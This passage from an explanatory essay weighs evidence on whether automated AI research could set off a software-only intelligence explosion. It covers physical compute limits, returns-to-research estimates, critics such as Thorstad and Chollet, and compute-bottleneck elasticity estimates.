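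After that, growth at the same rate would need new kinds of chips or much more energy. The known limit for ordinary chips is Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would allow about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, compared with 10^13 today. The table shows how long each source of growth they consider would last at a growth rate of 3.3-fold a year.

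| Source of growth | Room for growth | Time at 3.3× a year |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient chips of the present type | 200× | 4.4 years |
| A larger share of today's electricity | 100× | 3.9 years |
| New chips, up to about Landauer's limit | 10,000× more | 7.7 years |
| Solar power on Earth | 3,000× | 6.7 years |
| Solar power in space, using the sun's entire output | 1,000,000,000× | 17.4 years |

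Even if we could use the sun's whole output, computing power could keep growing at the present rate for only about 40 years. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could extend this if it proves practical. So exponential growth in compute has to end within a few decades at most. But physics would allow computing capacity to grow by many orders of magnitude before then, more than enough for a very large increase in AI capability.

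Davidson and colleagues also estimate how far software could improve. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime. They assumed that training OpenAI's then unreleased GPT-6 would take 10^29, so matching the brain's efficiency would cut the computation needed by a factor of 100,000. Better data than people learn from, and better algorithms than the brain's, might cut it by a further factor of 10^4 to 10^12. The midpoint for the total reduction is a factor of about 10^13. This estimate is the least certain part of what they call a rough research note, because it treats operations in a brain and operations on a chip as equally useful. If the figure is even approximately right, physical limits on software are too distant to stop an explosion early.

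### Whether AI can pay for its own chips

Construction and money are likely to limit the growth of computing power long before physics does. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Developers have cancelled projects worth $85 billion over the past three years.

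AI could help to pay for more computing power. A more capable model earns its developer more money, which can be spent on chips to train a still more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues call this an economic feedback loop. It can run within one company, through its revenue, or through the whole economy, if AI raises national income and some of the increase is invested in data centres. Unlike a software-only explosion, this loop relieves the shortage of chips.

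The loop's strength depends on how much revenue extra compute brings in. If 1 percent more compute leads to more than 1 percent more revenue, and the company spends a constant share of its revenue on chips, the loop can speed up growth without outside funding. If revenue rises by less than 1 percent, each round of the loop adds less than the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues report that revenue at the leading AI companies has roughly tripled each year, with some companies growing much faster. If effective compute grew 13.5-fold a year over the same period, 1 percent more effective compute went with about 0.4 percent more revenue. Counting only training compute, and leaving out better algorithms, raises this to about 0.7 percent. The calculation is crude, because revenue also rises as existing models find new customers, and the full revenue from a new model may take years to arrive. But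 it suggests that the loop between compute and revenue has not been strong enough to sustain acceleration by itself. Investors have paid for most of the spending because they expect much higher revenue later.

Their money is limited as well. If AI companies spent 0.5 percent of the world's annual income on computing and tripled that amount every year, their spending would exceed that entire income within five years. AI would have to increase world income very quickly to postpone this, and it has not yet done so. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms in the past three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected it to raise output by only 0.8 percent over the next three. But present revenue may understate what AI could eventually earn. Experiments on how much money people would want in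 exchange for giving up chatbots suggest that users value them at far more than they pay.

### When construction is slower than software

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models what happens if software improves faster than companies can build data centres and power supplies. In the model, a company can use an AI system only if it has enough compute to run it, and the amount needed rises exponentially with the system's capability. Burtsev uses two illustrative assumptions, not estimates: a superintelligent system needs 100 times as much compute as one with broadly human abilities, and computing capacity grows at a continuous rate of 25 percent a year.

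In one of his scenarios, software takes nearly 12 years to get from the human level to superintelligence, which needs 100 times as much compute. If the company has eight times the compute it needs for the human-level system when that software is ready, its capacity has to grow another 12.5-fold. That takes about ten years, so the hardware is ready before the software. If it starts with twice the compute it needs, capacity has to grow 50-fold, which takes almost 16 years and delays superintelligence by about four years. If it starts with three-quarters of what it needs, the company has to wait more than a year to run even the human-level system.

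AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, much faster than Burtsev assumes. At that rate, it would increase a hundredfold in less than four years, so the company in this scenario would hardly have to wait. In his fastest scenario, however, software makes the same hundredfold gain in about five and a half months, while computing capacity would grow only 1.7-fold. Unless the company started with about 58 times the compute it then needed, it couldn't run what its researchers had designed.

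Burtsev treats this as a limit on using AI systems and assumes that software keeps improving in the meantime, but he acknowledges that compute can also affect research. If a company lacks the hardware to run the AI systems that would have designed its next model, its software will improve more slowly too. How much more slowly depends on how far better algorithms can reduce the compute each system needs, and on how quickly researchers can keep finding them.

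## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI can look for them

Better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers usually find the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more effort. Progress speeds up only if the research workforce grows faster than the effort each improvement takes.

Forethought's study of software-only explosions, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates this with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, AI systems are twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. Ideas also get harder to find if each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, but progress speeds up. The second doubling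 then takes a month and a half, the third just over a month, and efficiency would in theory become infinite after eight months.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

Many economists model this race with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it is:

d*A*/d*t* = *R*^λ·*A*^(1−β)

*A* is algorithmic efficiency, *R* is research effort (for now, the number of researchers), and d*A*/d*t* is how fast efficiency rises. Dividing by *A* gives the percentage growth rate, *R*^λ/*A*^β.

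The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41 percent faster. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the growth rate that a team of fixed size can achieve halves every time efficiency doubles. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find.

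If research effort doubles, the growth rate of efficiency, *A*, immediately becomes 2^λ times as high, then falls as efficiency rises and ideas get harder to find. It returns to its old level once *A*^β has also grown by a factor of 2^λ, which takes λ/β doublings of *A*. This ratio, the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort, is the returns to research, *r*. If effort grows exponentially, cumulative effort grows at the same rate, so *r* is the same whether it is measured against effort or cumulative effort.

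Once AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of chips, the number of researchers grows in proportion to *A*. Replacing *R* with *A* makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ−β). The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, which means that *r* is above 1, and falls if *r* is below 1. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

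| *r* | β | First four doublings (months) | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 40 months |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | about 1,000 years |

Duplicated work also affects the speed of an explosion. If λ and β are both halved, *r* is unchanged, but at *r* = 2 the first four doublings take 12, 10.1, 8.5 and 7.1 months, and a thousandfold gain takes 62 months instead of 40.

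Progress can also be very fast for a while when *r* is below 1. Forethought guesses that millions of AI researchers might cut the doubling time of software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes 32 times better in 300 days, even though each doubling takes longer than the last. If *r* is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

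### What falling research productivity implies

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues. They calculated research productivity by dividing a technology's growth rate by the research effort behind it, which they measured as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. For computer chips, the growth rate stayed roughly constant between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18.

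Thorstad uses this result to argue against what he calls the singularity hypothesis, the claim that an intelligence explosion will happen. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. One of his examples from other fields is drug research, where a billion dollars, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement.

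In Forethought's faster example, the eleventh doubling takes 58 times as many papers as the first, but by then there are 1,024 times as many researchers. Falling research productivity would prevent acceleration only if it fell faster than the workforce grew.

Research on chips has had high returns. At one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort grew 18-fold, or about four doublings. That makes *r* about 5. Forethought cites Davidson's earlier estimates of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and 5 for graphics chips since 2006, but warns that both may be too high. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimated β at about 3, which makes *r* about a third if λ = 1. Research productivity has fallen in both cases, but *r* is above the threshold for chips and below it for the whole economy.

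The forum essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a factory that spends $5 million on research to save $300,000 a year, far too little to pay for the next round. It suggests comparing AI progress with research spending, and treats progress that depends on exponentially growing spending as evidence against an explosion. This test has the same problem, because chip progress also depended on exponentially growing spending, yet its *r* was about 5. The comparison is useful only if it includes how many doublings of progress each doubling of spending brought.

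Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom is more successful. In Bostrom's model, intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumes that constant research effort keeps doubling a system's capability every 18 months, roughly as Moore's law and better software had done, which amounts to setting β to zero. Thorstad correctly replies that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant. But correcting the error does not remove the explosion. If AI systems do the research, the speed of progress is proportional to *A*^2 when β is 0 and to *A*^1.8 when β is 0.2, the value for chips, which still leads to hyperbolic growth. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad needs evidence that β is larger for AI than for chips, or that better chips do much less for intelligence than for transistor counts.

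The philosopher David Chalmers argued for an intelligence explosion with less evidence than Bostrom. His "proportionality thesis" is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. As support, he pointed out that the modest difference between Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of the field, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer. Both objections seem right, and estimates of *r* are a better basis for the argument because they cover whole fields over many years.

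### Estimates for software

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho discuss how to make such estimates in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). The method compares the growth in a field's algorithmic efficiency with the growth in research effort, which for image recognition means the number of researchers. Forethought reports the results of Epoch's work with this approach:

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
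|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, used to find the best plan under constraints such as budgets | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning Atari-style games and similar tasks from less data | 1.6 |
| Checking whether a logical formula can be true | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but the one for image recognition has a 90 percent range of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's preliminary work suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models.

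Forethought adds a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In a survey of many types of algorithm, median efficiency on large problems rose 28 percent a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew about 7 percent a year between 1970 and 2014. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 4. This estimate deserves little weight, as Forethought acknowledges, because most programmers and graduates never try to invent better algorithms.

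Forethought then raises its estimates because they leave out some kinds of progress. Combining better training methods with gains from post-training and from running models faster might increase *r* by up to a factor of two. New abilities, as opposed to more efficient versions of old ones, might double it again. These adjustments give an *r* of about 1 to 4, which Forethought lowers to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which the stock of chips is fixed.

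These adjustments are judgements rather than measurements, and they affect the result more than the original data does. The final range of 0.5 to 2 is centred on the threshold of 1, running from half the threshold to twice it. Forethought concludes that a software-only explosion is "at least decently likely" but that nobody can be confident either way. The evidence supports that uncertainty much better than it supports the claim that an explosion is likely.

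Counting researchers is one of the main difficulties in estimating *r*. If the efficiency of language models doubles every eight months, *r* is 2.25 if research effort doubles every 18 months, but 0.75 if effort doubles every six months. The growth rate of effort depends on whether the count includes everyone who publishes on AI or only the staff of the leading companies, because these two groups may have grown at very different rates. Researchers' average ability may also have changed as the field grew. If it fell, a head count exaggerates the growth in effort and makes *r* look too low.

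Estimates of efficiency are no more precise. Epoch AI estimates that efficiency grows between twofold and fiftyfold a year, or between 1 and 5.6 doublings. With the same count of researchers, *r* could therefore vary by a factor of more than five. Most studies also measure the compute needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers that a fixed stock of chips can support depends on the compute needed to run a model. Forethought expects training and running efficiency to improve at roughly similar rates, and a company can also use more efficient training to make each AI researcher more capable.

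Estimates of *r* that leave out compute are probably too high. Computing power grew quickly in all of these fields, so some improvements attributed to researchers may have been possible only with more and larger experiments. Forethought lowers its range for this reason, but the right correction depends on how well extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

The equation itself might also be wrong. Forethought's evidence for it is mostly indirect, such as the steady fall in the cost of solar panels each time cumulative production doubles. *r* also cannot stay constant forever, because it must reach zero when no better algorithms remain. If the limit is as distant as Davidson and colleagues estimated, *r* could stay above 1 for a long time, but their estimate was very uncertain. Forethought points out that an explosion is more likely if companies automate AI research soon, before they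 have used up many of the available improvements.

Thorstad holds that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. Chip research has had an *r* above 1 for decades, so such a value is not extraordinary. The claim that *r* will stay above 1 while AI improves by many orders of magnitude is much stronger, and no measurement directly supports it.

### The complexity brake

An older version of the objection is about scientific knowledge in general. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technology improves at least exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. He described this as a pattern as old as evolution, and later predicted a singularity by 2045.

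Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed this date in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). According to AI Impacts' summary of the essay, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. To write that software, people would have to understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. Understanding the brain by 2045 would take a massive acceleration in science, which Allen and Greaves expected a "complexity brake" to prevent. In a passage that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they explain that as scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated.

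Kurzweil (2011) replied within a week in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his later book. He also argued that the brain's design must be simpler than it looks, because the human genome compresses to about 50 million bytes and only about half of that concerns the brain. The genome's size limits how long the instructions for building a brain can be, but short instructions can produce something very hard to understand.

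He had a better argument about software. Between 1988 and 2003, faster processors made one linear programming problem roughly a thousand times faster to solve, and better algorithms made it a further 43,000 times faster. But Epoch's estimate of *r* for linear programming is only 1.1, so fast progress does not necessarily mean high returns to research.

AI companies mostly avoided the problem that Allen and Greaves considered difficult by building language models without a detailed theory of the brain. The complexity brake may well have slowed neuroscience, but it did not slow AI nearly as much as Allen and Greaves expected.

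AI research could still have its own complexity brake, as more methods have to work together and researchers need to know more to improve them. For people, part of the difficulty is learning what others have already found. Thorstad concedes that AI systems have an advantage here, because they can store large amounts of knowledge very well. But he argues that most of the problem remains, since any sensible researcher, human or artificial, makes the easiest discoveries first.

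The values of λ and β estimated from human researchers may therefore be wrong for AI systems. If some of the measured rise in difficulty comes from the time people need to learn a growing field, β would be lower for AI systems that can absorb the literature quickly, which would raise *r*. If copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas, λ would also be lower, which would reduce *r*. None of the estimates for software separates these effects.

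### Linear progress in practice

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that bottlenecks and diminishing returns make the progress of self-improving systems linear in practice. His main example is science, where discoveries lead to better instruments and computers, which help scientists make further discoveries. The number of researchers has also grown exponentially. Yet in his view mathematics does not advance much faster than it did in 1920, and medicine has improved at a roughly constant rate for decades.

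In Jones's equation, Chollet's claim of linear growth corresponds to an *r* of 0.5, if the number of researchers grows in proportion to *A* and λ is 1. Efficiency then rises by the same amount each year, so successive doublings take 12, 24, 48 and 96 months. Naam's square law for the difficulty of designing a mind, which Gwern disputes, also gives an *r* of 0.5, because each doubling of cumulative work brings half a doubling of intelligence.

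Yudkowsky had already replied to this kind of argument. He argued that people have reinvested the gains from agriculture, science and computers in many things, but never in larger brains, faster neurons or better basic methods of thought. An AI system could make the equivalent changes to itself, so its growth might be much faster than any in human history. This is a good reason not to treat science as a complete example of self-improvement, because scientific discoveries do not multiply scientists the way better algorithms multiply AI researchers. But it does not show that *r* is above 1, since the additional researchers would still face harder problems.

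Whether past progress looks linear also depends on the scale. A graph of transistor counts curves steeply upward, but a graph of how many times they have doubled is a straight line. Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential growth in computing power brought at most linear gains in performance. He infers that exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs to grow faster than exponentially.

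For chess and Go, the study used Elo ratings, which are a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score ten times as much in their games, and a player rated 800 points above should score a hundred times as much. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This argument doesn't apply to measures like the accuracy of a weather forecast, where exponential growth in computing power may produce only linear improvement.

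Thorstad asks his opponents for a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, published after his paper, is a reasonable candidate. It has grown exponentially, but so have the computing power and research effort behind it, so *r* cannot be inferred from the trend alone. Thorstad also asks whether anyone believes that computers became 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, when the number of transistors on the best chips grew by that factor. Defenders of an intelligence explosion do not have to believe this, because increasing the number of AI researchers can also sustain the feedback loop, as can making them more intelligent.

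Yudkowsky thinks extending past trends is the wrong method in any case. He compares AI research to the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. As the team withdrew a rod that absorbed neutrons, the neutron level repeatedly rose and then levelled off. After one more withdrawal, each neutron produced 1.0006 new ones on average, and the level doubled every two minutes without levelling off. Fermi had predicted this because he understood the physics. Someone who knew only the earlier readings would have expected the level to level off again. Yudkowsky did not claim that AI would behave like uranium, and he admitted that nobody understood intelligence well enough to make a prediction like Fermi's.

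Researchers estimate *r* to try to gain part of that understanding before AI systems take over the research. But near the threshold, a small error in *r* greatly changes the predicted pace of progress. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, the tenth takes about four months at *r* = 1.2 and nearly five years at *r* = 0.8. Epoch's range for image recognition includes both values, with 0.8 at its lower end.

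## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce computing power

An *r* above 1 leads to a software-only explosion only if research effort doubles whenever the number of AI researchers doubles. But if the additional researchers must share a fixed number of experiments, research effort less than doubles, and progress may slow even though *r* is above 1.

### Why testing ideas takes compute

Theory rarely predicts whether a change will improve a language model, so researchers train small models with and without it and compare them. Suppose a company plans a training run of 10^26 operations. The same amount of compute is enough for 5,000 comparisons if changes can be tested at a ten-thousandth of that scale, but only five if they have to be tested at a tenth of it.

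Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, because some methods save more compute in large models than in small ones, as the Transformer did, and others help only small models. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) call the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed for this reason. But researchers can already predict some results by training a series of small models of increasing size and extrapolating the trend to larger ones, and more research might improve such predictions.

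AI companies use far more compute for research than for training the models they release. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. About $500 million of this, or 10 percent, went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other work. Epoch AI counted only the run that produced each released version as final, not the trial runs before it. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

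Companies would not spend this much on experiments unless they found them valuable. But a company with plenty of chips and few researchers has little reason to think hard before each experiment, so its spending does not show how many it could do without.

### Dividing chips between thinking and testing

AI systems that do research also need computing power. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) a day. In one test of AI research skills, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts of up to eight hours. If that equals a day's work by a human researcher, OpenAI could run about 20 million AI researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

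This workforce would use all of the company's inference compute, leaving none for customers. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would take no more compute to run than current models. If the company also wanted to run more experiments, it would have to use chips that were running its AI researchers.

Suppose thinking and experiments have equal weight, σ is 0.5, and a company starts with half its chips on each. Better algorithms then let each AI researcher run on a hundredth of the computing power but do not change how much experiments need. If the company leaves its chips where they are, it has a hundred times as many researchers, and research becomes 1.98 times as fast. It does better by moving chips to experiments until researchers use only 9 percent of them. It then has 18 times as many researchers as at the start and 1.8 times as many experiments, and research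 is 3.3 times as fast. If researchers needed no computing power, all the chips would run experiments and research would be four times as fast.

In this example, moving chips therefore raises the ceiling from two to four but does not remove it. Data on how companies divide their chips would be useful evidence, but Cunningham and colleagues found none on how much of the companies' research spending goes to running AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report what share of research spending goes to compute, and suggests reporting inference and training separately. According to the paper, the share is easy to report because companies already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

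### What companies bought as compute became cheaper

Whitfill and Wu made what they describe as the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. They used yearly data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from between 2014 and 2024, with 27 data points in all. None of the companies had run an experiment on itself, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how purchases changed as prices changed. If each company buys the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, then:

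ln(*K*/*H*) = σ·ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

*K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. Suppose wages stay the same and the price of compute halves. At σ = 0.5, the company raises its compute per employee by 41 percent, so its spending on compute falls relative to wages. At σ = 2.58, it buys six times as much compute per employee, and its spending on compute triples relative to wages.

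Whitfill and Wu's main estimate is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it. On this reading, thinking and compute can easily replace each other, and scarce compute puts no ceiling on research.

Whitfill and Wu then changed one assumption. Larger models may need larger experiments, so the relevant quantity may be the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. They defined this number as *x* times research compute divided by training compute, where *x* measures how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, *x* is 1,000.

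In the example with σ = 2.58, the company bought six times as much compute per employee when the price halved. If its training runs also became six times as large, each experiment at a given fraction of that size now costs three times as much, and the company runs as many per employee as before. The same purchases now imply a σ of zero, because the company has not replaced any experiments with staff despite the higher cost. In the real data, Whitfill and Wu's estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

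They repeated both estimates with different data and assumptions:

| Version | σ for research compute | σ for near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, which is true of the right-hand column, but the 0.89 in the left-hand column is below 1. This version allows for better algorithms, which make each unit of compute more useful and so lower its effective price further. A σ of 0.89 implies a ceiling, although with equal weights it would be more than 300 times the present speed. The standard error is 0.10, so the true value could easily be above 1.

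The data are also weak. The staff numbers include people who do no research. For many years and companies, Whitfill and Wu had to estimate wages from sources such as job advertisements, and they partly guessed which chips each company used. Most seriously, their only figure for the ratio of research compute to training compute was 1 to 3, from a news report about OpenAI in 2024, and they applied it to every company and year.

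If the ratio is constant, so is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. The near-zero estimate of σ therefore depends entirely on changes in staff numbers, and Whitfill and Wu warn that it could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed a lot. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year implies a ratio of about 9 to 1, because it counts only the runs that produced released models as final training. Using a different ratio would not affect σ as long as the true ratio stayed constant over time.

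Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the two versions. The first has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its result. They conclude that the possibility of a software-only explosion depends heavily on whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. In a later paper with Cunningham and others, they say it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as training runs grow.

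### Reasons to doubt the bottleneck

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, considers these bottlenecks the best objection to a software-only explosion, but he expects them to be weaker than estimates from other industries suggest.

Epoch argued for a bottleneck using the σ of 0.7 from American factories. It acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, and gave the factory figure as one example of how common such bottlenecks are. Davidson calculates that a similar σ in AI research would limit it to about six times its present speed. He finds it implausible that even trillions of superintelligent researchers would be limited to less than ten times the present speed, and has some doubts about limits below 30. He bases his view that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0 mainly on this judgement, which he formed partly by talking to AI researchers.

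Davidson gives thinking and compute equal weight, but Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending in 2024 went to compute. With a two-thirds weight on compute, a ρ of −0.2 limits research to 7.6 times its present speed, less than Davidson thinks plausible. A limit of 30 times would require a ρ of about −0.12. His argument therefore depends on his judgement about the maximum speed, and he concedes that a sceptic could accept a lower one.

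Davidson also expects AI researchers to learn from smaller experiments. Critics reply that only tests close to full scale are reliable. He answers that algorithmic progress has not slowed, even though training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, so the world can run far fewer such tests. If training compute grew 4.5-fold a year and the world's AI chips 3.3-fold, the number of possible tests fell by a factor of about 22 in ten years.

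This is good evidence that progress does not need a fixed number of large tests. But the leading companies may not have had to manage with fewer, because they may have obtained a larger share of the world's chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite estimates that staff at these companies grew two- to threefold a year. More thinking may have made up for fewer tests, as Davidson would expect, but nobody has separated the effect of hiring from that of a larger share of chips.

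Better researchers could also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose staff were all as good as its best employee with one whose staff were all as good as its median employee. Their median guess was that the first would progress six times as fast. The sceptic in Davidson's note replies that a company can optimise its experiments only so far. After that, the sceptic argues, progress slows because ideas keep getting harder to find and each one takes more experiments.

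*PrimeScientist* (2026) reports a small test of whether more thinking can replace some experiments. Across six tasks, an AI system that spent part of its inference budget on planning got results comparable to or better than those of a system called AutoResearch, with 29 percent fewer research attempts (112 versus 158). The extra thinking clearly replaced some testing, but an intelligence explosion would require a far larger saving.

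Davidson's remaining argument is that researchers need experiments rather than compute itself, and better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. The number of experiments then grows along with the number of AI researchers, rather than staying fixed.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* includes the opposite possibility, that better software does not much reduce the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu's second version shows how this could happen. If a company uses better algorithms to get a more capable model from the same training compute, a test at a hundredth of that model's scale still takes as much compute as before, so the company can run only as many tests as before.

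The company could avoid this by making its models cheaper for a while rather than more capable. It would then have many more AI researchers and experiments, but the researchers would be no more capable. It could later use them to develop more capable models, if what it had learned from the cheaper ones still applied.

Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software-only explosion at 10 to 40 percent after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He defines it as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year without more hardware.

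### Correcting the returns to research

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill calculated how scarce compute affects estimates of *r*. They first estimated *r* from the number of researchers or papers in three areas of AI, without allowing for compute. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent ranges were wide, and only the one for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, was entirely above 1.

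Ho and Whitfill then supposed that the stock of chips stays fixed. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59 percent of the two combined. A more detailed calculation, which counts only research staff but includes their equity, gives about 75 percent. Ho and Whitfill used the average, about two-thirds. If σ is 1, research effort is then *L*^(1/3)·*K*^(2/3), where *L* is thinking and *K* is experimental compute. With *K* fixed, doubling research effort takes eight times as many AI researchers.

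An explosion therefore requires an *r* above 3 instead of 1. Equivalently, the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 shrink to between 0.4 and 0.63, below the usual threshold of 1. Using Ho and Whitfill's averages without the correction, Chan and colleagues calculate that if efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about a year and a half. The first four doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 and 2 months. With the correction, they take 4.5, 6.6, 9.6 and 14 months.

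Ho and Whitfill made another estimate from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Its compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, while language models became about three times as efficient each year. This gives an *r* of about 0.96 before the correction and 0.32 after it. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting that research would raise *r*.

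Dividing *r* by three is right only if σ = 1 and with these spending shares. With the equal weights that Forethought uses, the divisor is two. If σ is not 1, the divisor changes as thinking becomes more plentiful. For example, if compute's initial share is two-thirds, a tenfold increase in thinking makes the divisor 21 at σ = 0.5 but only 1.6 at σ = 2.

The correction also assumes that better algorithms make AI researchers cheaper but leave experiments as expensive as before. An alternative model of research at constant compute drops this assumption:

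growth rate of *A* = constant × ((*A*^*q*·*K*)^(2/3)·(*A*·*L*)^(1/3))^λ / *A*^β

*K* and *L* are now the fixed amounts of compute for experiments and for AI researchers. The exponent *q* measures how far better algorithms reduce the compute an experiment needs. If *q* is 0, they don't reduce it at all, and if *q* is 1, they reduce it as fast as they reduce the compute needed to run an AI researcher. Progress speeds up if *r*·(1 + 2*q*)/3 is above 1.

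| *r* before the correction | Corrected, *q* = 0 | Corrected, *q* = ½ | Corrected, *q* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1.2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 1.9 | 0.63 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

The constant-elasticity function describes how much research a company can do with its inputs at one moment. This model also tracks how past discoveries make those inputs more productive. When *q* is 1, σ no longer matters, because thinking and experiments grow at the same rate. When *q* is lower and σ is below 1, experiments eventually determine how fast research advances, but progress can still accelerate if *r*·*q* is above 1. With an *r* of 1.9, that requires a *q* of at least 0.53.

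Whitfill and Wu's conclusion that an explosion is implausible if σ is below 1 therefore depends on *q* being close to 0. *q* would be 0 if tests had to stay at a fixed fraction of ever more capable models, and close to 1 if researchers could keep learning from models of constant ability. Whether *q* is closer to 0 or 1 may matter more than the exact value of σ.

AI researchers may become more capable as well as cheaper. If each doubling of efficiency made the AI workforce as productive as one four times its size, an *r* of 1.5 would reach the threshold even with *q* at zero and σ at 1. Nobody knows whether to expect an effect that large.

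All these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but no leading company expects its supply to stay fixed. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research compute would rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly three times its total compute budget for 2025.

### Experiments on the bottleneck

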